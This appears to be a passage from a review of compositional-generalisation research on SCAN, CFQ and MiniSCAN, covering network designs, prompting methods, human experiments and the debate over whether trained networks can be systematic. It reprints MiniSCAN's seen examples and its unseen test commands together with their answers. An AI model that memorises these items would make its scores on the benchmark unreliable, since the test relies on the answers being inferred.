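This criticism applies most strongly to the easier splits. The damaged networks scored no more than 2.7% on "jump" and 17.8% on length, so working phrase by phrase was not enough for those splits. But once Bastings and colleagues added eight longer "jump" commands to the training set, the damaged networks reached 99% on SCAN while scoring no more than 4% on NACS.

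### Architectures, added data and pretraining

Researchers soon found ways to solve the hard splits. The first systems mostly relied on one observation about SCAN, that the meanings of the words and the structure of the command can be handled separately. If a network learns that "*x* twice" means *x* followed by *x*, it only has to look up *x*. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019), Dessì and Baroni had already reached 69.2% on "jump" by using ordinary convolutional networks, a design better known from image recognition. Furrer and colleagues put the specialised systems side by side with pretrained models (scores in per cent):

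| System | "Jump" | "Around right" | Length | Maximum compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| GECA | 87.0 | 82.0 | – | – |
| Meta seq2seq | 99.9 | 99.9 | 16.6 | – |
| Synth | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| LANE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| T5-small, not pretrained | 1.4 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| T5-small, pretrained | 84.1 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| T5-11B, pretrained | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 |

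CGPS gives the network two separate representations, one for what each word means and one for which word to attend to next. GECA adds training data instead of changing the network. It finds fragments that occur in similar contexts and swaps them. If "walk" and "jump" share a context and the data contains "walk twice", GECA can add "jump twice", which returns the withheld kind of command to the training set.

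Meta seq2seq and Synth are trained on many other small grammars before they are applied to SCAN's. Synth then produces a set of symbolic rules equivalent to the original grammar. For both, someone must supply a family of grammars close to SCAN's. LANE doesn't need one. One of its modules reduces a command to expressions with variables, and another translates these and stores the results in a memory.

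Success on SCAN did not always carry over to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, each paired with a database query. Keysers and colleagues introduced CFQ alongside their measure. On its maximum compound divergence splits, CGPS scored 7.1%, while a standard recurrent network with attention scored 14.9%. Furrer and colleagues did not test LANE or Synth on CFQ and expected both to need substantial changes first.

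T5 is a transformer that Google trained on a large amount of text. Its pretrained versions nearly solved the "jump" split without any special design for SCAN. They did badly on the length split, and the largest version did worst. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together inside the network, which makes it easy to substitute "jump" for "walk". That would help less with whole phrases and not at all with longer outputs.

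### Least-to-most prompting

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) solved the length split without training on SCAN. They used code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family, and two prompts. The first contains eight examples of how to break a command into parts. The second contains 14 commands, each with its translation and an explanation.

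*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists the parts: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates "look right", and the program adds this answer to the prompt before the model translates "look around right". The process continues in the same way, so each translation only has to extend an earlier one by one word.

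Least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% on the length split. Showing the model the same 14 translations without explanations gave 16.7%, and showing them with explanations but without breaking up the command gave 16.2%. The gain therefore came from breaking up the command. In seven of the 13 remaining errors, the model treated "after" as "and", and in the other six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around".

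Zhou and colleagues emphasise that other systems had trained on more than 15,000 examples. But they chose their 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN construction, rather than sampling ordinary commands. Their explanations also spell out the rules, for instance that "turn around right" repeats the output of "turn right" four times. The other eight examples show how to break a command into parts, and eight are enough because the grammar is so small. The model had little left to infer, so the score mostly measures how well it applies rules.

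The prompt also includes "jump right thrice" and "turn around right". Zhou and colleagues report equally high accuracy on the other splits, but these examples show the model the kinds of combinations that the "jump" and "around right" splits were designed to withhold. The length split is less affected because all the examples are short. However, the model wrote repetitions in a compact notation, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them, so it never had to write out 48 actions. The two weaker prompts used the same notation, so it cannot explain the difference between the methods.

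### Results from 2025 and 2026

A small system can do as well if it has the rules. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) describes MIRAGE, which combines a transformer of 1.19 million weights with a component that stores and applies rules. The transformer trains on an endless supply of random grammars and never on SCAN. It receives the complete grammar with each command and resolves one layer of the command per pass. The rule component then replaces the resolved part with a single symbol, and the transformer processes the shorter command in the next pass.

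MIRAGE scored 99.6% on the full set of commands and more than 99% on the length and "jump" splits. A transformer trained directly on SCAN scored 13.6% on the length split and 0.4% on the "jump" split. Without labels for which rule to apply first, MIRAGE's accuracy on the full set fell to 71.9%. When the researchers gave each rule slightly wrong information about how many items it takes before or after its keyword, accuracy fell to 0.065%.

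Like least-to-most prompting, this result shows that a network can apply a grammar reliably once it has one, but the network doesn't induce the grammar itself. To extract the rules from solved examples, Noviello and colleagues offer a symbolic search and a model based on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They tested the whole system only on SCAN, whose few rules have no exceptions.

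The length split is still hard for language models trained on SCAN's own examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared two ways of training the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each next piece of the correct answer. Their reinforcement learning followed a first round of fine-tuning. The model wrote eight complete answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. One version rewarded only exact answers, and the other gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern.

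The comparison also covered CFQ and COGS, a benchmark in which the solver turns English sentences into logical formulas. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and training | SCAN length | SCAN "turn left" | COGS | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuning | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, exact-answer reward | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama, partial credit | 23.4 | 70.7 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
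| Qwen, fine-tuning | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen, exact-answer reward | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, partial credit | 21.8 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but the best length score is only slightly above the 20.8% that a small recurrent network reached in 2018. It seems to have taught the models little that was new, and mainly made them more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. When Fu and Liu gave each model ten tries and counted a command as solved if any answer was correct, the fine-tuned model reached 23.8% on the length split, and the two reinforcement-learning versions reached 23.8% and 24.4%.

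Most of the wrong sequences were close to correct. On the length split, Llama's outputs matched the right pattern at 92% of positions, but a single wrong action makes a whole sequence count as wrong. Both models are small, date from 2024, and answered without the step-by-step decomposition that had worked in 2022, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

### When "jump twice" is no longer new

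The "jump" split works only if the experimenter controls all of the network's training data. Lake and Baroni's networks started with random weights, so they could learn the word only from the single command "jump". Pretraining on ordinary text exposes a model to thousands of sentences containing "jump", including phrases like "jump twice", even if the SCAN training set leaves such commands out.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in compositional benchmarks with words absent from the pretraining data. The accuracy of pretrained models dropped sharply, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. Part of the pretrained models' advantage had therefore come from having been trained on the original words.

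Knowing the words is only part of the advantage of pretraining. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made them worse. Models evidently learn something from text or code that helps them combine parts, even parts that are new to them.

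The T5 results show that knowing English does not help much with the length split. But SCAN's commands and answers have been on GitHub since 2018, and papers on SCAN print many of them along with the rules. A model trained on a large share of the web may have seen the test set of every split, including the length split, which is a problem for public benchmarks in general.

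## MiniSCAN: an invented language in 14 examples

MiniSCAN reduces SCAN to seven invented words and four colours. The solver reads a command such as "lug blicket wif" and answers with a row of coloured circles. Four of the words stand for single colours: "dax" is red, "lug" is blue, "wif" is green and "zup" is yellow. The other three are functions, which act on the words around them:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times.
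- "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, starting and ending with the first. (The word has nothing to do with ACRE's Blickets.)
- "Kiki" reverses the order of the two parts on either side of it.

Lake and colleagues picked functions that are hard to express with one English word, and phrases whose order would sound unnatural in English, so that people could not succeed by translating word for word. Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, reprint all 14 seen examples:

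| Words involved | Seen examples |
|---|---|
| Colours only | dax → RED; lug → BLUE; wif → GREEN; zup → YELLOW |
| "Fep" | lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE; dax fep → RED RED RED |
| "Blicket" | lug blicket wif → BLUE GREEN BLUE; wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| "Kiki" | lug kiki wif → GREEN BLUE; dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |
| "Kiki" and "fep" | lug fep kiki wif → GREEN BLUE BLUE BLUE; lug kiki wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE |
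| "Kiki" and "blicket" | wif kiki dax blicket lug → RED BLUE RED GREEN; wif blicket dax kiki lug → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

"Zup" appears only once, by itself, but every unseen command contains it. It plays the part that "jump" plays in SCAN's "jump" split.

### The grammar

Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, write languages of this kind as lists of rewrite rules. In their notation, slightly simplified, the rules for MiniSCAN are:

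- dax → RED, lug → BLUE, wif → GREEN, zup → YELLOW
- *u* fep → [*u*] [*u*] [*u*]
- *u* blicket *v* → [*u*] [*v*] [*u*]
- *x* kiki *y* → [*y*] [*x*]

The letters *u* and *v* stand for single colour words, while *x* and *y* stand for any string of words. Square brackets mark a part that still needs translating. A rule applies only when its left side matches the whole phrase.

The command "wif blicket dax kiki lug" then takes three steps:

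1. The "blicket" rule does not fit, because "dax kiki lug" is not a single colour word. The "kiki" rule does fit, and it gives [lug] [wif blicket dax].
2. "Lug" becomes BLUE.
3. "Wif blicket dax" becomes GREEN RED GREEN.

The result is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. A solver that knows what each word does can still get this wrong by grouping the words differently. If it works out "dax kiki lug" first, it gets BLUE RED, and putting "wif" on both sides of that gives GREEN BLUE RED GREEN.

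The command is itself one of the seen examples, so a careful solver can reject this reading. But the example alone does not settle the grouping, because a solver that simply works from left to right also gets it right. The other seen example with "kiki" and "blicket" is needed as well:

| Command | "Kiki" divides the command first (correct) | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN | GREEN BLUE RED GREEN |
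| wif kiki dax blicket lug | RED BLUE RED GREEN | RED GREEN BLUE RED GREEN | RED BLUE RED GREEN |

Each simple reading order fails on one of the two commands. Similarly, the example "lug kiki wif fep" shows that "fep" triples a colour before the order is reversed. Its output has three greens and one blue, whereas a solver that reversed the colours first and then tripled the result would produce six circles.

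The examples don't settle how to read other combinations. In "dax blicket lug fep", "fep" might triple only the blue, giving RED BLUE BLUE BLUE RED, or the whole of RED BLUE RED. None of the 14 examples or ten unseen commands combines the two functions without a "kiki" between them. Qiu and colleagues chose not to test language models on longer MiniSCAN commands because so few examples could leave several plausible readings.

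### What people could learn

Lake and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The experiment had four stages. The first three, in random order, each taught one function from two examples, with the four colour words also on the screen. The last stage showed all 14 examples and tested commands with more than one function.

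In each stage, participants first practised by reproducing an example's output while it was covered, and the program corrected their mistakes. Then they answered new commands without feedback. The examples they had seen stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them. To stop people from finding answers by elimination, the researchers offered six colours, two of which had no word. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reanalysed the same data and report that the experiment took 23 minutes on average.

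The researchers excluded five of the 30 recruits for missing at least two attention checks, which asked about examples whose answers were visible. They also excluded answers from any stage in which the person had not passed the practice. This left 25 people for "fep", 24 for "blicket", 22 for "kiki" and 20 for the combined commands.

People gave exactly the right sequence for 84.3% of the commands with one function and 76.0% of those with several. The results for the individual commands, with the words and colours converted to the standard assignment, were:

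| Unseen command | Correct output | People who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| zup fep | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW | 88% |
| dax blicket zup | RED YELLOW RED | 88% |
| zup blicket lug | YELLOW BLUE YELLOW | 79% |
| zup kiki dax | RED YELLOW | 86% |
| wif kiki zup | YELLOW GREEN | 86% |
| wif kiki zup fep | YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN | 85% |
| zup fep kiki lug | BLUE YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW | 85% |
| lug kiki wif blicket zup | GREEN YELLOW GREEN BLUE | 65% |
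| zup blicket wif kiki dax fep | RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW | 70% |
| zup blicket zup kiki zup fep | six times YELLOW | 75% |

These scores are far above chance. Someone who knew that an answer had two circles and picked the colours at random would be right 2.8% of the time. The last two commands are longer than any of the seen examples, which have at most five words and four circles, and people still got 72.5% of them right. The final command is a weak test of "kiki", though, because someone who forgot to reverse the parts would also answer with six yellow circles.

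People averaged 80.7% across all ten commands, or 72.0% with no exclusions. The higher figure is the better estimate of what people can do once they have paid attention and learned the examples. The lower figure also matters when comparing people with machines, because excluding those who failed the practice removes some who tried and did not find the rule.

### Networks trained on the same examples

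Lake and colleagues gave the 14 examples to recurrent networks of the kinds that had done best on SCAN. Each network went through the examples about 700 times. Since a large network can easily memorise so little data, they also tried smaller versions, down to three units per layer. No design averaged more than 2.5% on the unseen commands. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on the same examples and used its errors on the test commands to choose when to stop training, an advantage no other model had. The transformer scored zero in all ten runs.

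Akyürek and Andreas trace such failures to a confusion between what a word means and where it has appeared. During training, yellow occurs only in an output of length one, so when "zup" appears in a longer command, the network produces colours it has seen in longer outputs.

They corrected this by giving a recurrent network a small dictionary. Before training, a simple procedure looks for pairs of a word and a colour where the word is in the command exactly when the colour is in the output. It finds the four colour words and ignores the functions. While writing an answer, the network can either choose the next colour as usual or look up a word from the command.

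With the dictionary, the network averaged 79% over 16 runs, almost the same as the human score. But it was right nearly every time on the eight shorter commands and never on the two longest, where people scored 70% and 75%. The dictionary let it use "zup" in familiar patterns but did not help it build longer ones.

The people and the networks also learned under different conditions. People saw the functions one at a time, received corrections during practice, and had spent years learning a language. The recurrent networks started with random weights and were not taught the functions one at a time. The results show that these networks do not learn the grammar from ordinary training on 14 examples, but they don't explain how people learn it so quickly.

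### The mistakes people made

One-to-one translations, in which each word becomes exactly one circle, made up 24.4% of all human errors. For example, a participant might answer "zup fep" with a yellow circle and one of another colour, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. Another common mistake was to keep the order of the words, so that "zup kiki dax" became YELLOW RED instead of RED YELLOW. This accounted for 23.3% of the errors on commands with "kiki". Lake and colleagues call it iconic concatenation and point out that many natural languages show a similar preference, for instance when people describe events in the order they happened.

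Two further experiments examined these habits using examples that did not determine the answer. The first also looked at mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. For example, when children who know the word "ball" see a ball and a spatula and hear a new word, they take it to mean the spatula.

The researchers recruited 28 people, kept the 22 who passed the attention checks, and told them that several answers could be reasonable. When "dax" was red and only red and blue were available, 18 of the 22 answered "zup" with a single blue circle, and 20 in all chose something other than plain red. This suggests they assumed that different words have different meanings. People relaxed this assumption when other examples contradicted it or when six colours were available instead of two. Lake and Baroni report that 68.2% of answers were consistent with it across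 all trials of this type.

People had a stronger habit of following word order. In trials that gave no example of how to combine words, 93.9% of answers kept the order of the command. In other trials, every available colour already had a word, so people had to give a new word either a colour that was taken or a more complicated meaning, such as a sequence of colours. The answers split evenly between the two.

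In the last experiment, twenty-nine people guessed the meanings of seven commands made from five unknown words, without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave every word its own single colour and kept the words in order, which satisfies all three preferences.

### Is the grammar's answer the only right one?

In the main experiment, these mistakes can reasonably be marked wrong. The examples on the screen showed "kiki" reversing two colours and "fep" turning one colour into three, so a person who kept the order or translated one word at a time was ignoring evidence. But no answer was wrong in the two later experiments, so scoring answers against a single key would have measured how closely people agreed with the designer of the scoring program.

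Even in the main task, the 14 examples also fit rules with odd exceptions, such as one in which "fep" works differently with yellow. People do not seriously consider these rules because they expect a word to mean the same thing wherever it occurs. Lake and colleagues argue that such expectations make generalisation possible here but also mislead people about function words. For example, expecting each word to stand for one colour helps people interpret "zup" but misleads them about "fep".

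A perfect score is therefore a reasonable target for a machine, though it doesn't describe human performance well. Lake and Baroni compared two models of the human answers, both assuming that people have found the grammar. The first treats mistakes as random slips. In the second, people sometimes translate one-to-one or mix up the two parts that a function combines. The second predicted the answers much better, with a log-likelihood of −357 compared with −539 (closer to zero is better). Some of that advantage was to be expected, because they had first noticed the two kinds of mistake in the same data. They conclude that people follow systematic rules most of the time but "are not purely algebraic machines".

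### A network that writes the grammar

Nye and colleagues, who informally named the task "Miniscan", also used it to test Synth, their system that scored 100% on SCAN's "jump", "around right" and length splits. Synth's network takes the seen examples and generates a list of rewrite rules, which an ordinary program then applies.

The network learned to do this from randomly generated languages, each with three or four colour words and two to four functions. For every language, it received 10 to 20 examples and had to reproduce the grammar behind them. One recurrent network turns each example into a list of numbers, and another writes the grammar piece by piece, using the examples relevant to the current rule.

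At test time, the network generates candidate grammars one after another, and the program checks whether each grammar's rules reproduce every seen example. The search stops at the first grammar that does, or after 30 seconds, which allows roughly 1,000 attempts at about 35 per second. If no grammar reproduces every example, the system keeps the one that reproduces the most.

On the task that people had taken, the scores were:

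| System | Accuracy on the unseen commands |
|---|---|
| Writes a grammar and searches | 98.75% |
| Writes a single grammar without checking it | 37.5% |
| Writes the colours directly (meta seq2seq) | 25% |

All three systems had practised on random languages, so practice alone does not explain the first result. Most of the difference between the first two comes from checking, which is possible because a program can run a written grammar on examples with known answers. When a network goes straight from a new command to colours, its answer can't be checked this way.

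The search also helped with languages more complicated than those in training. With seven functions instead of the usual two to four, the full system answered 96.0% of the unseen commands correctly, and with 13 functions it answered 77.5%. Without the search, the scores were 59.5% and 52.5%. Longer outputs did not lower the full system's accuracy, since a correct rule works at any length.

A grammar can pass the check and still be wrong. When Nye and colleagues supplied only a few randomly chosen examples, several grammars often fitted all of them but gave different outputs for the unseen commands. With 50 or more examples, the chance of an error on any unseen command fell below 1%. Lake and colleagues' 14 examples are enough for a near-perfect score partly because the designers chose them to determine the answers to the test commands.

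As on SCAN, the system also had the advantage of training on grammars of the same general form as the test grammar. People had not practiced on such languages before the experiment, although they had their own expectations about how words combine. In 2023, Lake and Baroni took up the separate question of whether practice on many small languages can make a network systematic without written rules.

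### The version for language models

Qiu and colleagues turned the experiment into a benchmark of 100 text tasks. Each has the usual 14 seen and 10 unseen examples, with colour names such as BLUE in place of the circles. They drew new pseudowords for each task to avoid the problems that SCAN's familiar English words cause with pretrained models. In one task, "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" has the same function as "fep", so the correct output for "siun mcneilt" is BLUE BLUE BLUE. The colour names are still English, but a variant of the benchmark replaces them with pseudowords.

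Qiu and colleagues also asked models to write a grammar for a parser to apply. The instructions require a fixed format and include the sample rule "##A twice -> ##A ##A", where "##A" is a variable. Each rule must also have a priority number that tells the parser which rules to consider first. The model uses these numbers to express the grouping that people had to infer for "kiki". The instructions therefore give the model some help that direct prompting does not, since they reveal that the hidden rule is a grammar and show what one of its rules might look like.

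The order of the examples in a prompt can greatly affect a model's score. When Lake and Baroni put all ten unseen commands into one prompt, GPT-4 scored 58% with the examples ordered from shortest output to longest, but only 14% with the examples in random order.

Qiu and colleagues made the benchmark's 100 tasks by changing the words in Lake and colleagues' examples, so every task has the same three functions and the same commands. A high score shows that a model can reliably recover this grammar under many vocabularies, but it gives little information about grammars with other functions. Nye and colleagues tested those by generating new grammars.

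## Whether a trained network can be systematic

Nye and colleagues' system solved MiniSCAN by writing out a grammar and checking it against the examples. In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried to get the same result from a network that writes no rules, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. A transformer trained only on the 14 MiniSCAN examples had scored zero, so they trained theirs on 100,000 other small languages and then included the 14 examples in its input. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality because the network is trained to learn new languages instead of a single one.

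### One training item

A program generates each training language at random, with four colour words and three function words. For each function word, it sets whether the function acts on one part of a command or two, whether those parts must be single words, and how copies of them are arranged in the output. One function might turn *u* and *x* into *x u x u u*. The network gets up to 14 solved examples per language, but not the rules, and has to produce the outputs for new commands.

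Goodale and Mascarenhas give a shortened training item in which "dax", "fep" and "kiki" are colours and "blicket" means "three times". With colours filled in, the network's whole input is one string:

kiki blicket | dax → RED | fep → BLUE | kiki → GREEN | dax blicket → RED RED RED | fep blicket → BLUE BLUE BLUE

The unsolved command comes first, and its correct output is GREEN GREEN GREEN. "Kiki" appears in the examples only by itself, as "zup" does in MiniSCAN, so the network has to get the colour for "kiki" from one example and the effect of "blicket" from two others.

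After each batch of 25 languages, training adjusts the weights to make the correct outputs more likely. Since "kiki" may mean red or stand for a function in the next language, storing its meaning in the weights would be useless, but a general way of inferring meanings from the examples helps in every language.

The weights stay fixed during the test. Lake and Baroni excluded the MiniSCAN grammar from the training set, along with every version of it that used other words or colours. Individual functions such as "repeat three times" could still occur in training as part of other grammars.

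### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni trained several versions of the network. The "algebraic" version was trained only on the grammar's answers. The main version was meant to behave like the people in the MiniSCAN experiment, who made errors about a fifth of the time, so a fifth of its training targets came from a procedure that imitates human mistakes. For half of these targets, the procedure translated the command one word at a time. For the other half, it applied the rules but sometimes swapped the two parts that a function combines.

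On the MiniSCAN test, the most systematic training run gave the correct output for every command when the network produced its single best answer. When the researchers instead sampled answers according to the probabilities the network assigned to them, the results were close to those of people:

| | People | Network (sampled answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all ten commands | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct, outputs longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
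| One-to-one translations, share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Word order kept, share of errors with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The match in the first row is weak evidence that the network learns as people do, because its training targets were designed to be correct about 80% of the time. The types of error were also built in, but their proportions still differ from the human ones. The network tended to do worse on the same commands as people did (a correlation of 0.79), which is more informative, although there were only ten commands.

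Lake and Baroni also measured how well each model predicted the individual human answers. The second column below covers the experiment in which people guessed the meanings of seven commands without any examples. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | MiniSCAN answers | Guesses without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar with random slips | −538.8 | – |
| Symbolic model with human preferences | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
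| Algebraic network | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Network trained on human-like answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| One network trained for both experiments | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On MiniSCAN, the human-like network and the symbolic model that makes the same kinds of mistake perform almost equally well. The network does better on the guesses, where it had trained on other participants' answers and could pick up any pattern in them. The symbolic model had only the three preferences the researchers wrote into it.

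The method also worked on parts of SCAN. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the verbs and directions during training but kept the meanings of words such as "twice" fixed. Error rates fell to 0.22% on the "jump" split and 0.04% on "around right", but the network got every command in the length split wrong.

From these results, they concluded that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks give no reason to expect systematicity. They added that the method works when a new language resembles the training languages, even if its commands are unlike the examples given for it, but does not extend to kinds of generalisation that the network has not been trained on.

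### New commands for the same network

In a reply that first appeared in 2023 and was last revised in June 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the algebraic network on commands that Lake and Baroni had not used. They kept the 14 examples, generated 100 random commands from the same grammar, and ran each command with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 commands correctly under every assignment, 25 under none, and 24 under only some.

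In MiniSCAN's usual vocabulary, one command could be "lug blicket zup kiki zup fep", and the correct output is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW BLUE YELLOW BLUE. The network got this command right under 46% of the 4,320 assignments. Under another 24%, it grouped the words as if "blicket" applied to everything after it. Its answers under the remaining 30% fit no grouping of the words.

Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network had handled in the original test. That is a poor comparison, because the right and wrong groupings both produce six yellow circles. A better one is "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", another of the original ten commands, which has the same structure but three different colours. The network got all ten right, so it can handle the structure with some words but not others. Random commands may sometimes be ambiguous, but the two examples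 that combine "kiki" and "blicket" determine the grouping in the failed command.

Accuracy also depended on which colour the network had seen only in isolation. For the same command, it was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, even though the colours are interchangeable in the grammar. Brenden Lake suggested to the two critics that the fixed order of the examples might be responsible. Shuffling the examples raised overall accuracy to 64%, but it still ranged from 41% for yellow to 76% for red.

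Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "fep" from "three times" to other numbers of repetitions. In training, every function had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers, but it could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. It failed at once and nine times even when the command was one of the solved examples and it only had to copy the answer.

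The failure at nine adds little to what Lake and Baroni had conceded, since the network had never produced an output that long. The failure at one is harder to excuse, because that output is shorter than those the network had practised. The critics also trained new networks without any functions of length four, and these could not reliably repeat something four times, although they had practised shorter and longer functions. Lake and Baroni had reported that their best network could infer some rules absent from its training. Apparently it handles a new arrangement of a practised length more easily than a new length.

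Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, asked how new the test languages were. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to monitor training. If the choice of words and colours is ignored, 179 of these had a set of three functions that also occurred together in a training language. A network could therefore do well on them by recognising the set and working out which word stood for which function. This criticism does not apply to the MiniSCAN test itself, because Lake and Baroni had excluded its grammar from training under any renaming.

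On the worst three of the 200 languages, the network answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the commands correctly. In one of these languages, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times". Woydt and colleagues ran the version trained on human-like answers, so some mistakes were to be expected, but far fewer than these.

### Whether people would do better

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that human mistakes do not excuse a network from being fully systematic, because competence differs from performance. Someone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" may stumble over a similar sentence because they are tired or once had a bad experience with a man called Bill, but such slips do not show that they lack the underlying ability. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the algebraic network, which was supposed to represent that ability without the slips because it had trained only on correct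 answers.

This reply counts against the claim that the network has learned the rules and merely makes slips in applying them. It doesn't show that people would do better, because nobody tested people on the new commands. In the original experiment, 70% and 75% of participants got the two longest commands right, which is not far above the network's 64% with shuffled examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not show the network's pattern of errors, and say that those who claim success should test this.

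Some indirect evidence supports their view. In the earlier experiments, people gave up the assumption that two words cannot share a meaning when the examples contradicted it. The network kept producing at least two circles for a function, even with examples to the contrary in its input. But the human result concerned the meanings of colour words, so it is only a rough guide to what people would do with a function that repeats a colour once.

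Later data on people do not settle the matter either. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), each participant learned one of eight further grammars from 14 examples. The researchers chose these grammars because one type of network had answered every test command in them correctly in all five training runs, so the results can't show whether people succeed where such networks fail.

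### Behaviour and explanation

Another argument in the reply would hold even if the network made no mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate it with a language of four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store these as a list of unrelated items and use all of them perfectly. But if every speaker of the language had exactly these four sentences, the list would not explain why, since a mind could just as easily store a list of three. An account with two names and one relation does explain it, because those parts combine to form all four.

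On this view, a network's good performance is not enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked for a theory that would make it surprising to find a mind that grasps *aRb* but not *bRa*. Lake and Baroni report what their network does, but their method does not guarantee that a trained network will be systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that the advantage of symbols is limited. One can design a symbolic system that allows *a* only in first place and so blocks *bRa*, but this requires an extra restriction. Without it, the system is simpler and systematic by default. The argument therefore depends on which theory needs fewer special assumptions, and someone who cares only about predicting behaviour may reasonably see no problem for the network.

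In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations. They argue that good test results are evidence of systematic representations only if the test cannot be passed without them. They use a scale from Hadley (1994), on which the highest level, strong systematicity, requires handling a word in a position that it never occupied in training. MiniSCAN meets this standard if "training" means the 14 examples, where "zup" only appears alone, but not if it includes the 100,000 practice languages, where the same words appeared in various positions with other meanings.

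Vegner and colleagues add that failures are also ambiguous. A system may have structured representations but be unable to use them in a particular test, much as a distracted child may fail a task they understand. The errors that Goodale and Mascarenhas found are therefore strong evidence about the network's behavior but weaker evidence about its internal representations.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, looked inside a similar but smaller network. It had trained on 10,000 small languages and answered 98% of new test items correctly. Suppose that A is red, B is blue, and the example "A S B" gives blue, red. The question is "B S A". The network works out the answer roughly as follows:

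1. It marks each colour with the position of its word in the question. Red gets position 3, because A is the third symbol, and blue gets position 1.
2. It marks each colour in the example's output with the position of its word in the example. The first output, blue, came from position 3, and the second, red, came from position 1.
3. It matches the two sets of positions. The first colour of the answer must be the one marked 3 in the question, which is red, and the second must be the one marked 1, which is blue.

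Tang and colleagues tested whether the network depended on these marks by swapping its internal position information for A and B. The part of the network that selects the next colour then shifted from red to blue, as their account predicted.

This mechanism depends on positions, whichever symbols fill them, so it explains why a network that can answer "A S B" can usually answer "B S A", which is the kind of explanation the critics found missing. However, the analysis covers only questions with one function, and the command that Goodale and Mascarenhas examined most closely combines three. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could also accept the whole analysis and reply that the network has simply implemented a small symbol system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted a network could do.

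### Where the practice might come from

In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that ordinary training never rewards a network for combining known parts in new ways, so a network's failure to do this shows little about what networks can learn. Networks acquire the skill once training rewards it and provides enough practice.

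If that is right, systematicity should have gaps wherever practice is missing, and the critics' results with one, four and nine repetitions fit this prediction well. Irie and Lake accept that a network trained this way will probably not generalise to very different problems, and that someone usually has to design the practice tasks by hand. Their paper does not address the individual failures reported in the reply. To apply to people, the account would also need to explain why human abilities don't have similar gaps, or show that they do.

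Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their procedure, which trains a network on 100,000 artificial grammars, is not a realistic model of how children develop. They suggest that children may get similar practice from constantly meeting new words and having to use them in new sentences. Irie and Lake suggest the same about language models, since ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in several combinations.

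Goodale and Mascarenhas object that GPT-4 presumably had plenty of such practice and still scored only 58% on the MiniSCAN commands. This is a fair point against the idea that broad experience is automatically enough. But GPT-4 did far better than a transformer trained on the 14 examples alone, and it dates from 2023 and has since been replaced by much stronger models. Its much lower score with the examples in random order is better evidence of the fragility the critics have in mind.

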